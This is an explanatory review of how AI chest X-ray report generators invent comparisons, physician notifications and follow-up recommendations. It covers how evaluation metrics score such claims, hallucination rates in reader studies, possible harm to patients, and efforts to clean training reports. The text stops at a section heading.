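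In another example, a language model misses comparisons that a keyword search would find. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues) inserts artificial errors into reports to train error-detection software. Sentences about past reports or scans get a separate label, "neutral", because an algorithm could not judge their accuracy without more context. The language model Llama 3.1 assigns the labels.

In one of their printed examples, Llama 3.1 labels the sentence "Comparison is made to previous study" as "neutral", as intended. But it labels two sentences that imply a comparison as "correct". One reports the removal of a chest tube, and the other states that a device "remains" over the mediastinum. A reader would need an earlier study or the patient's history to confirm either. Both keyword lists contain "remov" and "remain", so either list would have caught both sentences. One example cannot establish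 an error rate, but statements about removed tubes and remaining devices are routine in hospital reports.

### What the standard scores reward

General scores of report quality are more common than dedicated counts of unsupported claims. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight scores behind the ReXrank leaderboard, all of which compare the generated report with the radiologist's reference report.

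BLEU-2 measures how many of the generated report's words and two-word sequences also occur in the reference report, and penalizes reports that are shorter than the reference.

RadGraph-F1 compares the content of two reports. As *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains, a program turns each report into a graph, with clinical terms as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It then counts the nodes and edges that the graphs share, computes an F1 score (which penalizes both extra and missing items) for nodes and another for edges, and averages the two scores.

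RadCliQ combines BLEU and RadGraph-F1 with BERTScore, which compares word meanings as a language model represents them, and a measure that compares labels for 14 conditions. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reports that RadCliQ came closer to radiologists' judgments than the other scores compared. RadCliQ includes BLEU, although *Faithful AI in Medicine* notes that BLEU did not match those judgments well.

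Suppose that a radiologist, who had the earlier film, wrote "the heart is enlarged and unchanged". One model, working from the current film alone, writes the same sentence. Another writes only "the heart is enlarged". Their BLEU-2 scores depend on whether someone has first cleaned the reference report by removing the comparison:

| Generated sentence | Score against the original reference | Score against the cleaned reference |
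|---|---|---|
| the heart is enlarged and unchanged | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| the heart is enlarged | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The shorter sentence scores 0.61 against the original reference, because all its words and word pairs match but the length penalty multiplies its score by e<sup>1−6/4</sup>. The longer sentence scores 0.63 against the cleaned reference, which is the geometric mean of its matches on four of six words and three of five pairs. Switching from the original reference to the cleaned one therefore moves the higher score from the model that guessed to the model that reported only what the film shows.

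RadGraph-F1 can have the same effect if its extraction program picks out "unchanged" as a clinical term. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* argues that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1.0, because the extraction program makes mistakes. A word-for-word copy would avoid this penalty, because the program would make the same mistakes on the copy and the reference. The score can therefore favor a report that repeats the radiologist's phrases, including comparisons, over an equally accurate report in different words.

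Banerjee and colleagues scored their models against both kinds of reference. Against the original reports, their starting model had a RadGraph-F1 of 0.2005, and a version trained to avoid comparisons had 0.1937. Against reports from which GPT-4 had removed most of the comparisons, the order reversed, with 0.1924 for the starting model and 0.1932 for the version trained to avoid comparisons. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable, though the reversal is what one would expect from the BLEU example. The cleaned reports still contained 36% of the sentences that the 43 strings had matched in the originals, which would weaken the effect.

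*RIHA* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of a guess that improves a report's score. The radiologist's report says "No prior", meaning that there was no earlier film to compare. The paper's model, which received a single X-ray, wrote "No prior for comparison", while a simpler baseline model wrote nothing about earlier films. The phrase "no prior" matches the radiologist's report and so helps the BLEU score, but the single X-ray could not show whether the hospital had an earlier film.

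In a second case, the radiologist called the outlines of the heart and mediastinum "unchanged" and the model called them "stable". BLEU gives no credit for a synonym, though BERTScore can. The figure highlights matching findings in color as evidence of the model's superior performance. Chen and colleagues also compare the reports on 14 diagnostic labels, but none of these describes change over time, so neither word affects the score on that test.

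### When leaving out a comparison counts as an error

Some scoring schemes treat comparisons explicitly. Rao and colleagues list six categories of error that Yu and colleagues defined in 2023 for generated reports:

- a finding that is not there
- a missed finding
- a wrong location or position
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that is not in the reference impression
- the omission of a comparison that describes a change from an earlier study

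The last two concern comparisons, and both are scored against the radiologist's report. An invented comparison is not counted as an error if the radiologist made the same one. A model that never makes comparisons gets an error whenever the radiologist described a change, even if the model received no earlier film. The scheme has no category for communications or recommendations.

FineRadScore, one of the scores on the ReXrank leaderboard, is broader. A language model lists the line-by-line corrections needed to turn the generated report into the reference report, and rates the severity of each from 1 to 4. An invented phone call or recommendation would need a correction, so the method can in principle penalize all three kinds of claim. But a report that leaves out the radiologist's phone call would need a correction too, even though the model that wrote the report could not have known about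 the call. Zhang and colleagues also keep only the highest severity rating for each report, so an invented call does not affect the score if the same report contains a more serious error.

It is unclear whether any automatic metric from 2025 or 2026 handles comparisons, communications and recommendations together. Lim and colleagues' definition of hallucination is broad enough to cover invented comparisons and messages, but three thoracic radiologists had to apply it.

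## How often do report generators make unsupported claims?

The best available measurement is a reader study by Lim and colleagues of 478 patients from an emergency department in Seoul, published in *European Radiology* in June 2026. The researchers gave each of five report generators one frontal film per patient and left blank inputs such as an earlier report or the patient's age. Three thoracic radiologists looked at each film and rated six reports on it, five from the models and one from the hospital's radiologists, in random order and without knowing the source. They marked a report as containing a hallucination if it included anything that could not come from a single frontal film.

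| Source of the reports | Ratings marked as hallucination (of 1,425) | Rate | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 1 | 0.1% | 5 |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 4 | 0.3% | 10 |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 77 | 5.4% | 275 |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 157 | 11.0% | 32 |
| MedVersa (Harvard University) | 175 | 12.3% | 46 |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft Research) | 248 | 17.4% | 19 |

A model with a low rate in this table can still misread films. Lingshu reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman who had none, which the researchers class as a false positive. The readers found an unacceptable and clinically significant misreading in 43.0% of their ratings of Lingshu's reports, compared with 24.5% for MAIRA-2, even though Lingshu had the lower hallucination rate.

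### How many reports contained a hallucination?

The denominator of 1,425 is the number of ratings, not reports. Three readers each rated the reports for 475 patients, after the researchers excluded three patients whose original reports contained measurements. Each reader's mark adds one to the numerator, so MAIRA-2's 248 marks could come from as few as 83 reports or as many as 248.

Two measures of agreement in the supplement narrow this range. Lim and colleagues give the percentage of each model's reports on which the readers agreed, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. If "agreed" means that all three gave the same answer, which fits the kappa values, the readers split on *s* = 45 of MAIRA-2's 478 reports. The kappa then implies a total of *m* = 253 marks, five of them on the three patients missing from the main analysis. Each split report has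 one or two marks, so the number *a* of reports that all three readers marked must satisfy

$$\frac{m-2s}{3}\;\le\; a\;\le\;\frac{m-s}{3}$$

For MAIRA-2, *a* lies between 55 and 69. The same calculation for the other models gives these ranges:

| Model | Kappa | Reports marked by at least one reader | Reports marked by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | −0.003 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 |
| MedGemma | 0.190 | 59–65 (12–14%) | 0–6 (0–1%) |
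| Lingshu | 0.571 | 73–92 (15–19%) | 13–32 (3–7%) |
| MedVersa | 0.776 | 71–82 (15–17%) | 36–47 (8–10%) |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.784 | 100–114 (21–24%) | 55–69 (12–14%) |

The rates for MAIRA-2 and MedVersa are fairly reliable, since the readers mostly marked the same reports. MedGemma's 5.4% is much less reliable. At least one reader marked about one in eight of its reports, but all three agreed on six at most. MedGemma writes long lists of possible explanations for its findings, and in one printed example the researchers highlight medical information that it had inferred. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether that kind of inference goes beyond what the image shows. Four AIRead reports were marked, each by only one reader.

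Counting ratings also makes the rates look more precise than they are. Because the readers largely agreed, the margin of error on MAIRA-2's 17.4% is closer to the 3.4 percentage points expected from 475 independent observations than to the 2 or so expected from 1,425. The researchers' statistical model accounts for repeated ratings of the same case when it compares the sources.

### What the study design does to the rates

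The radiologists' rate of 0.1% is low because the researchers excluded reports containing information that the study defines as hallucination. They excluded 19 patients whose original reports contained a comparison and two whose reports relied heavily on clinical information, and later left the three reports with measurements out of the hallucination analysis. With these 24 reports included, about 5% of the radiologists' reports would have contained such information, close to MedGemma's rate, but the radiologists could consult earlier films and records to support it. The exclusions were sensible because the readers had no earlier films with which to check a comparison, but they mean that the 0.1% doesn't show how radiologists normally write.

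MAIRA-2's rate comes from a test that did not give it the earlier study, lateral view and indication that Microsoft built it to use. The test was still fair for some patients, because people arrive at emergency departments with no earlier film on record, and a model that can run on a single image should not write comparisons when it has only that image.

The models also received different prompts. MedGemma's was "Describe this X-ray", while MedVersa's and Lingshu's asked for a report. Asking for a report may well produce more of radiologists' stock phrases than asking for a description, so part of MedGemma's advantage could come from its prompt. The researchers followed each developer's recommendations and did not test other wordings.

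Some models had higher rates for older patients. Readers marked 21.0% of their ratings of MAIRA-2's reports on patients aged 65 or older, compared with 13.0% for younger patients. For MedGemma, the figures were 7.6% and 2.7%. The models may be picking up clues that earlier imaging exists, since older patients are more likely to have had it. But older patients also have more abnormalities to describe, and the study does not separate the two explanations. Lingshu's rate was 17.1% for women and 6.9% for men, which neither explanation obviously accounts for.

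Length is another possible explanation, since a longer report has more room for mistakes. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found a fairly strong correlation between length and the number of errors that radiologists counted in 200 reports (Kendall's tau of 0.546, where 0 means no association and 1 means the same ranking). The reports covered different patients, so the correlation partly reflects how much there was to describe. Lim and colleagues' five models do not follow the pattern. MAIRA-2 wrote the second-shortest reports but had the highest rate, while MedGemma wrote by far the longest and had the second-lowest rate.

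Dividing each rate by the median length gives about 9.2 marks per 1,000 words for MAIRA-2, 3.4 for Lingshu, 2.7 for MedVersa, 0.3 for AIRead and 0.2 for MedGemma. MedGemma did about as well as AIRead per word, but the calculation somewhat favors MedGemma because a reader could mark a report only once, however many unsupported claims it contained. The rate per report is probably more useful to a radiologist who has to correct the draft.

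### Why was AIRead's rate so low?

Lim and colleagues disclose that the study's two senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead. One is its chief technical officer and the other is its medical director. An author with no ties to the company controlled and analyzed the data, but the senior authors had primary roles in the study's conception and methodology.

This seems unlikely to explain a gap of four marks to 248. The readers did not know which model had written each report, although some models must have been easy to guess from the reports' length. The choice of task matters more, because AIRead was the only model plainly intended for it. Its developers designed it to write reports from one frontal film.

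AIRead's training data may also have helped. The model was trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports, from 11 tertiary hospitals in Korea and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. At the Seoul hospital, fewer than 4% of the eligible reports contained a comparison. If the other Korean hospitals report as tersely, AIRead's training reports contained far fewer comparisons than those in MIMIC-CXR, the main training data for MedVersa and MedGemma on this task. AIRead could then score well in Seoul without any special ability to recognize what an X-ray cannot show.

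AIRead's structure may contribute as well. An image encoder first locates possible abnormalities and assigns them to 61 categories of finding, and a language model then writes the report from that output. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* attributes an apparent predecessor, KARA-CXR, to Soombit.ai. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which KARA-CXR wrote findings but no impression or recommendations. If AIRead uses the same format, its reports have fewer places to mention phone calls or follow-up scans. Soombit.ai has not released AIRead's parameters, but researchers can use the model through a website, so an independent group could run it on films from an American hospital and see whether the rate stays near zero.

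### Why HalluCXR's rates are so much higher

In May 2026, Wang and Li reported hallucination rates of 61.9% to 82.3% for six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These figures measure something largely different from the Seoul rates. Wang and Li's software searches each answer for 12 kinds of abnormality, such as pleural effusion or fracture, and compares what it finds with labels that another program extracted from the radiologist's report. An answer counts as a hallucination if it asserts an abnormality that is not among the labels or omits one that is.

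HalluCXR would pass the answer "Heart size normal and unchanged. Dr. Smith informed by phone" for a normal film, although it makes two unsupported claims. It would fail an answer that correctly describes a patient's pulmonary edema but misses a small effusion, even though that answer makes no unsupported claim. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, has a rate of 61.9% even though it cannot write "unchanged", because it matches the film to a list of labels instead of composing text.

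The denominators differ as well. Wang and Li gave each model three prompts for each of 856 films, for 15,408 answers in total, and the headline rates average over all three prompts. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 86.9% when the prompt asked for a description of all findings, 29.8% when it asked a yes-or-no question about one finding, and 96.5% when it asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). Only the first task resembles writing a report. A differential diagnosis has to name diseases the patient may not have, so the high rate there is partly due to the question itself.

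The choice of films raises the rates further. Wang and Li selected films by the number of labeled abnormalities. Of the 856 films, 250 had at least four abnormalities, any of which a model could omit. Only 18% were normal, compared with 33% of the films in Seoul.

Wang and Li also found that hallucinated answers were longer, averaging 1,297 characters against 402 for clean ones. Much of that gap arises because yes-or-no questions get short answers and have low error rates. Among the open-ended descriptions, a randomly chosen hallucinated answer had roughly a 65% chance of being longer than a clean one, compared with the 50% expected if length were unrelated to hallucination.

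Another 2026 evaluation of general-purpose models, *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, found hallucinations in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments of X-ray, CT and MRI images. Nearly all were fabricated imaging findings. Giving the models clinical context reduced the rate from 81.4% to 67.4%. These rates measure errors in interpreting images, so they don't show how often the models would invent an earlier study.

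The word "unsupported" has other meanings in this literature. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) calls a finding unsupported when it is missing from the radiologist's report, even if it is a real nodule that the radiologist overlooked. Instead of using the radiologist's report, Schwartz and colleagues have a second AI model estimate from the film whether each finding is present. This comes closer to measuring what the image supports, but their list of 69 findings doesn't include phone calls or recommendations.

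### Counts for each kind of claim

Lim and colleagues do not report separate rates for each kind of claim in either the article or the supplement. The printed examples, such as MedVersa's invented message to a physician, do not show how common each kind was.

One study from November 2026, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, counts comparisons separately. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested a baseline model and their own system, RG-MVR, on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. Two physicians judged that 20 of the baseline's 22 reports (91%) and nine of RG-MVR's (41%) contained an unsupported comparison. Unsupported statements about devices or procedures appeared in 15 of the baseline's reports and seven of RG-MVR's.

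Both percentages for comparisons are far higher than any from Seoul, but they are very imprecise. With 22 cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 71% to 99% for the baseline and from 21% to 64% for RG-MVR. The patients were also unusual, since 21 of the 22 had an abnormality of the pleura or chest cavity, and such patients often have repeat films. Fan and colleagues concede that they could not confirm which files the physicians saw or whether the review was blind. For each system, the physicians' notes on missed findings match word for word in 21 of 22 cases. Two people working separately would be unlikely to write such similar notes, so the review may in effect reflect one reader's opinion.

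The study is more useful for showing that an automatic score may barely change even when physicians find far fewer unsupported comparisons. Fan and colleagues also computed a "hallucination rate" from diagnostic labels. On the same 22 examinations, this rate was 92% for the baseline and 88% for RG-MVR, although physicians counted less than half as many unsupported comparisons with RG-MVR.

| Study | What counts as an error | What the denominator counts | Rates |
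|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Information that one frontal film cannot yield | One reader's rating of one report | 0.3–17.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | Unsupported comparison | Examinations | 41% and 91% |
| Wang and Li | Any of 12 abnormalities wrongly asserted or omitted | Answers to three kinds of prompt | 61.9–82.3% |
| *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* | Mostly fabricated imaging findings | Assessments of X-ray, CT and MRI images | 51.7–82.8% |

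No 2026 study appears to give separate rates for invented communications and recommendations. Lim and colleagues' definition covers communications, so their totals show that readers marked invented messages in at most 12.3% of their ratings of MedVersa's reports, and probably in far fewer. It is less clear whether the totals include recommendations, because the definition's examples do not mention them. One reader may have marked "CT is advised" as information from outside the film, while another accepted it as a reasonable response to a visible nodule.

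There also seems to be no published rate of invented comparisons for current general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash already have successors, and HalluCXR did not look for comparisons. Among medical models, Google has replaced the MedGemma version tested in Seoul. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the new version receives an earlier and a current film and classifies each of five conditions as improved, stable or worsened. This test measures whether the model's comparisons are right when it has both films, but not how often it makes a comparison when it has only the current one.

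## What harm can an invented comparison, notification or recommendation do?

An invented sentence can harm a patient if it is false, the radiologist signs it, and somebody acts on it. There appears to be no published case of this happening with an AI-drafted chest X-ray report. The best guide to the risk is therefore how doctors respond when they read "stable", "Dr. Smith was notified" or "CT is advised", and what happens in ordinary practice when such information is wrong or missing.

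### "Stable", "new" and "worse"

A lung nodule is a spot on the image up to 3 cm across. About 95% of nodules are benign, and growth is one of the main signs that a nodule may be cancerous. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, a solid nodule that has not changed for 18 to 24 months is probably benign, and doctors may stop follow-up scans. Growth of 1.5 mm or more needs further investigation. About 65% of patients with early-stage lung cancer survive for five years, compared with 10% of those with late-stage disease.

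A report that falsely calls a nodule "stable" can delay its investigation. Malignant solid nodules double in volume in 400 days or less on average. A 10 mm cancer that doubled in volume every 400 days would measure about 13 mm after 400 days and 16 mm after 800 days, when its volume would have quadrupled.

Some professional guidance assumes that a finding has been stable. One scenario in the American College of Radiology's *Radiologic Management of Pulmonary Nodules and Masses* concerns a smoker with a solid nodule of 1 to 3 cm whose diameter has not changed for two years. The expert panel thought that follow-up imaging alone may be appropriate. Panel members disagreed about needle biopsy, which eight of 12 ratings put in the "usually not appropriate" range and two in the "usually appropriate" range. If a generated report invented the two years of stability, a doctor who consulted this guidance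 would be reading advice about a different kind of patient.

"Stable" is weaker evidence in an X-ray report than in a CT report, because doctors normally use CT to measure nodules and follow them over time. When an X-ray unexpectedly shows an indeterminate nodule in someone aged 35 or older, the American College of Radiology's *Incidentally Detected Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodule* rates CT as usually appropriate and a second X-ray only as possibly appropriate. A doctor following this advice would order the CT unless earlier imaging had already made it unnecessary. An invented "stable" is most dangerous when it convinces the doctor that earlier imaging has done so.

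Wrongly calling a nodule "new" makes little difference if the patient has no earlier images, since the nodule would justify a CT anyway. It matters more when an old film in the archive shows that the nodule was there years ago. In four cases in *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT*, radiologists recommended further breast imaging, and doctors then obtained earlier images and found them sufficient for comparison. A doctor who believes the radiologist has already compared the images has no reason to look for old ones.

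The patient may then have tests that the old film would have made unnecessary. A chest CT exposes an adult to roughly 1 to 10 millisieverts of radiation, and a needle biopsy through the chest wall can cause a pneumothorax. The finding can also cause lasting worry. *Pulmonary nodule management* (Lam, 2026) cites studies in which most patients overestimated their cancer risk and some stayed anxious even after follow-up had shown the nodule to be benign.

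Calling a pleural effusion "stable" can prompt treatment instead of postponing it. Doctors usually treat effusions from heart failure with diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove more fluid. *Pleural Effusion* describes a study of 60 patients in which 89% no longer had an effusion two weeks after the initial treatment. According to *Effectiveness and Safety of Real-Time Transthoracic Ultrasound-Guided Thoracentesis*, patients with obvious heart failure do not normally need thoracentesis, in which a doctor removes the fluid through a needle. One exception is an effusion that persists despite effective diuretic treatment.

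"Effusion unchanged" after two weeks of diuretics suggests that the treatment is failing or that the fluid has another cause. If that comparison is false, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. Falsely calling an effusion new can also lead to an unnecessary procedure, because *Proposed Clinical Practice Guidance for Large-Volume Abdominal and Pleural Paracentesis* lists a new or unexplained effusion among the reasons for thoracentesis. Falsely reporting improvement could delay the diagnosis of an infection or cancer.

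Thoracentesis is fairly safe. In the study of ultrasound-guided thoracentesis, 0.83% of procedures caused a pneumothorax. But its benefit in heart failure is doubtful. *Can indwelling pleural catheters provide additional benefits in elderly heart failure patients* summarizes TAP-IT, a randomized trial in which early drainage did not increase the number of days patients spent alive and out of the hospital or reduce deaths within 90 days.

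If a report wrongly compares effusions, doctors have other ways to find out. A growing effusion often makes the patient more breathless, and an ultrasound scan before draining it would show how much fluid there is. A small nodule usually causes no symptoms, so a report that wrongly calls it stable could go unnoticed until the next scan, if there is one.

An invented comparison can also take the place of a finding. Banerjee and colleagues point out that "cardiac size is unchanged" leaves the reader unsure whether the heart is enlarged. The treating doctor can usually look up the earlier report if a radiologist wrote the phrase, but there may be no earlier report if a model invented it. CT showed an enlarged heart in 75 (16%) of the 478 emergency patients in Seoul whose films Lim and colleagues used. A doctor who took "unchanged" to mean "normal" would be wrong for about one in six such patients.

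### The call that nobody made

Besides urgent findings such as a pneumothorax, the American College of Radiology describes two situations in which a radiologist may need to do more than file a report. The radiologist may disagree with an earlier reading of the same images in a way that could affect the patient's health, or may find something significant and unexpected that can wait a few days but could become serious if it is forgotten. In these situations, it is appropriate to communicate by phone, in person, or by electronic message if the system records that the recipient has acknowledged it. The radiologist can ask someone else to pass on the message.

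The College presents this guidance as educational and cautions against using it as a legal standard of care. It also cites an Arizona case in which a concurring judge wrote that guidelines from medical organizations can help a court decide what a doctor owed the patient.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, separately requires them to have written procedures that define critical test results, state who reports them to whom, and set an acceptable time limit. Hospitals must also evaluate whether staff report these results on time. These requirements appear in the *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026. They are older than that document, since the new goals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals without adding requirements (OR Manager, 2025).

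A sentence such as "Dr. Smith was notified by phone at 4:00 p.m." is evidence that the radiologist met these expectations. Other readers of the report also take it to mean that they do not need to call.

Lim and colleagues report the case of a 26-year-old man who came to the emergency department with chest pain and whose X-ray showed a large right pneumothorax. Four of the five models they tested, including MedVersa, described the pneumothorax correctly. MedVersa also invented a statement about communication with a physician, although it had received only the X-ray. The researchers ran the models on stored images from past patients, so the statement could not affect the man's care.

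In a working hospital, a correct diagnosis in the report would make an invented call to the clinician more believable. Models are also most likely to invent such calls when reporting urgent findings, for which a real call matters most.

Suppose a radiologist opens such a draft near the end of a night shift. The pneumothorax is visible, and the draft already records a call to the treating doctor. The radiologist assumes that a resident made the call and signs the report. A coordinator who checks for urgent findings without a recorded call skips this report because it lists one. No one has called the treating doctor, who is busy with another patient and does not open the report for two hours.

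This sequence is hypothetical, and it would be less likely for the man in Seoul, because a doctor who orders an X-ray for sudden chest pain will often look at it without waiting for the report. The danger is greater on a ward, where a routine X-ray may show a pneumothorax that nobody suspected.

An invented call could also distort a hospital's safety checks. If the hospital measures response times from its reports, a call that was never made would count as a prompt one, and the staff who look for such failures would have no reason to investigate.

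The legal record would be wrong as well. If the patient came to harm, the report would suggest that the treating doctor had known about the pneumothorax and done nothing. The doctor could deny receiving a call, and phone records might support this. The radiologist would have signed a false statement, which could cast doubt on the rest of the report. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US malpractice law generally holds physicians responsible for negligence even when AI was involved.

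An invented notification may also mislead patients. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research showing that patients now view nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the examination does. A patient who reads that the doctor already knows about a finding may wait to hear from the doctor instead of calling.

### Advice for a different patient

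The right follow-up depends on facts about the patient that a film may not show. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* explains how this works under guidelines from the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists. For a single solid nodule that measures 5 mm on CT, the advice varies as follows:

| Patient | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Aged 60, no risk factors, nodule looks low-risk | None required, though doctor and patient may choose a CT at 12 months |
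| Aged 60, smoker | CT at 12 months, then again at 18–24 months if the nodule is stable |
| Aged 60, previous cancer | Guidelines do not apply; consider referral to a specialist |
| Aged 30 | Guidelines do not apply; consider referral to a specialist |

The nodule could look identical in all four patients. Earlier imaging can also change the advice, since a nodule that has been stable for two years may need no further scans. Lam considers the guidelines useful for deciding what to do first, but argues that the plan should also take account of the patient's health, values and preferences. A CT is of little use to a patient who would refuse treatment whatever it showed.

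It can be hard to say whether a particular recommendation is wrong, because radiologists disagree. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* cites an analysis that found some radiologists were nearly seven times as likely as others to recommend follow-up, after adjustment for differences between patients and examinations.

Doctors often follow such advice, though far from always. In the study of breast findings, 18 of 34 patients (53%) had the recommended breast imaging when the report directly advised it, and none of 16 did when the report described follow-up as optional. The findings probably differed too, since radiologists are more likely to insist on follow-up for suspicious ones. In *Imaging-Based Disease Assessment and Management Recommendations*, a study of patients with sarcoma (a cancer of bone or soft tissue), doctors carried out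 71 of 97 recommendations (73%). Only 36% of the 97 matched the advice of the hospital's panel of cancer specialists, so doctors must have carried out at least 36 that did not.

If doctors treated invented recommendations the same way, at least half would lead to a test. The share might be lower for lung nodules, because Lam cites a study in which fewer than half of the nodules found by chance received appropriate follow-up.

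An unnecessary CT can also lead to more tests. About a quarter of chest CTs show a nodule. If 1,000 people had a chest CT because of an invented recommendation, roughly 250 might have a nodule, and about 240 of those nodules would be benign. Many of these people would need further scans to confirm this. About a dozen people might have cancer, and some would be glad to have found it early, so an invented recommendation will occasionally help someone.

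Stating that "No further follow-up is needed" can be more dangerous than recommending follow-up, because it may persuade a doctor to cancel a scan that the patient needs. This recommendation also depends on the patient's age, history and earlier images.

Leaving recommendations out also has drawbacks. *The FIND Program* describes an effort at Trinity Health Oakland Hospital to improve the follow-up of findings unrelated to the reason for the scan. Reports recommended follow-up for 52 of 69 such findings (75%) before the program and 67 of 70 (96%) a year after it began. A draft with a well-founded recommendation might have helped with some of the 17 findings that had none before the program.

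### Documented and plausible harm

Failures of communication and follow-up injure and kill patients in ordinary medicine. NORCAL Group, a malpractice insurer, lists the cases of two patients who died, one after not being convinced that follow-up was urgent and the other after a delay in processing abnormal results before surgery. According to NORCAL Mutual's *Claims Rx*, a breakdown in communication anywhere between the radiologist and the emergency doctor can delay a diagnosis, injure the patient and lead to a lawsuit. In the insurer's closed cases, patients' lawyers and referring doctors expected radiologists to report critical findings directly. The American College of Radiology lists ten court cases about communication, decided between 1973 and 2008. Insurance files and court cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

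Invented text in medical records has also affected at least one patient outside radiology. Nolan (2025) reports that a man in London was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely stated that he had diabetes. The summary also mentioned suspected heart disease and gave a fake hospital address. Health service officials called the incident a one-off human error. The consequences were mild, but the case shows how an invented fact can trigger a routine process without a doctor deciding that the patient needs it.

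Ontario's auditor general found that most of the approved AI tools for writing up doctors' appointments had produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes. The OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) describes errors in testing and in some actual use, and treats injury to patients as a possible consequence.

The evidence about imaging reports is less direct. In a review of AI in medical imaging, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) warn that invented content can affect decisions about biopsies, cancer staging and treatment. Their examples are mostly errors about what the image shows, such as fabricated anatomy or a finding on the wrong side. The AI Incident Database includes a report that Google's Med-Gemini referred to a nonexistent "basilar ganglia" in a research paper's example about head CT. Google called this a misspelling of "basal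 ganglia", and no patient was involved.

The lack of a documented case of harm is weak evidence that invented comparisons, calls and recommendations are safe, because report generators are still new to hospitals. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted this designation to First Read, Aidoc's tool for drafting chest X-ray reports. The designation can speed up the agency's review, but it is not permission to sell the product. ECRI, a patient-safety organization, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

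Such cases would also be hard to recognize, because once a radiologist signs a report, an invented "stable" looks the same as the radiologist's own mistake. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the original draft and a list of the model's inputs. A hospital that did trace an injury to a draft might report it to the FDA or keep it in internal files, where researchers would be less likely to find it. Lim and colleagues did not study patient outcomes.

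### Would a radiologist's edits make the errors harmless?

Lim and colleagues suggest that a model such as AIRead could write drafts for radiologists to review and finalize. On this view, an invented sentence is a minor nuisance, because the radiologist knows which films were on the screen and can delete "unchanged" in a few seconds. The researchers' scale for clinical acceptability is consistent with this view, because it counts a generally accurate report that needs only limited edits as acceptable.

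Drafts may also prevent more harm than they cause. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, describes a test of First Read on more than 20,000 CT and X-ray images, in which clinicians made significantly fewer major errors when they used the tool. If that result holds in everyday practice, the reduction in major errors could outweigh the harm from a few extra invented phrases.

This argument assumes that a radiologist reviews every draft before anyone acts on it. Hospitals already use preliminary reports to guide urgent treatment, and the American College of Radiology accepts this practice. Lim and colleagues see a possible role for AIRead in emergency and frontline care, where speed matters. If a hospital released drafts as preliminary reports, a doctor could act on an invented sentence before a radiologist had read it.

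It also assumes that the radiologist notices the sentence and has the information to correct it. To check "unchanged", the radiologist has to open the earlier film, which takes up some of the time the draft was meant to save. Checking a reported call may mean asking colleagues, because any of them could have made it. If nobody did, the radiologist has to call the treating doctor as well as delete the sentence, because the deletion corrects the record but leaves the doctor uninformed.

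Finally, radiologists need to feel free to overrule the draft. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. AJMC describes the greater risk in cases where the AI has correctly detected a hemorrhage or cancer and the radiologist disagrees. Deleting an invented phone call should not carry this risk, but deleting "CT is advised" might. If the patient was later found to have cancer, a lawyer could point to the draft and ask why the radiologist had removed the advice. A radiologist who foresees that question may leave an unnecessary recommendation in the report.

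## Does removing such statements from the training reports work?

Removing unsupported statements from the training reports is the most direct way to keep the model from learning to write them. Several teams have tried this since 2022, and all of them found fewer unsupported claims afterward. But many comparisons usually remain, and careless cleaning also deletes real findings.

### Delete or rewrite?

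A developer can delete the whole sentence, delete only the words that make the comparison, or rewrite the sentence to describe the current film. Three phrases show why no single choice always works:

| Original phrase | Delete the sentence | Delete the comparison word | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large right pneumothorax | Loses a dangerous finding | Large right pneumothorax | Large right pneumothorax |
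| Resolved opacities in the left mid lung | Loses a negative finding | Opacities in the left mid lung (false) | No opacities in the left mid lung |
| Heart size is stable | Loses any mention of the heart | Heart size is | Depends on the film |

"Heart size is stable" is the hardest to rewrite because it does not say whether the heart is enlarged. Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students prepare their test reports, and told them to replace such a sentence with a description of the heart's current state, such as "heart size is abnormal". A person can check the film to do this, but software that receives only the sentence has to guess or omit the heart.

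Rewriting can also introduce errors. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) uses language models to tidy up reports generated by another model. One report originally stated no significant change in the heart's outline or in the pulmonary edema, and GPT-4 Turbo changed the edema finding to "No pulmonary edema". The same mistake in a training report would train a model to report no edema when it is visible on the film.

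### Deleting single words

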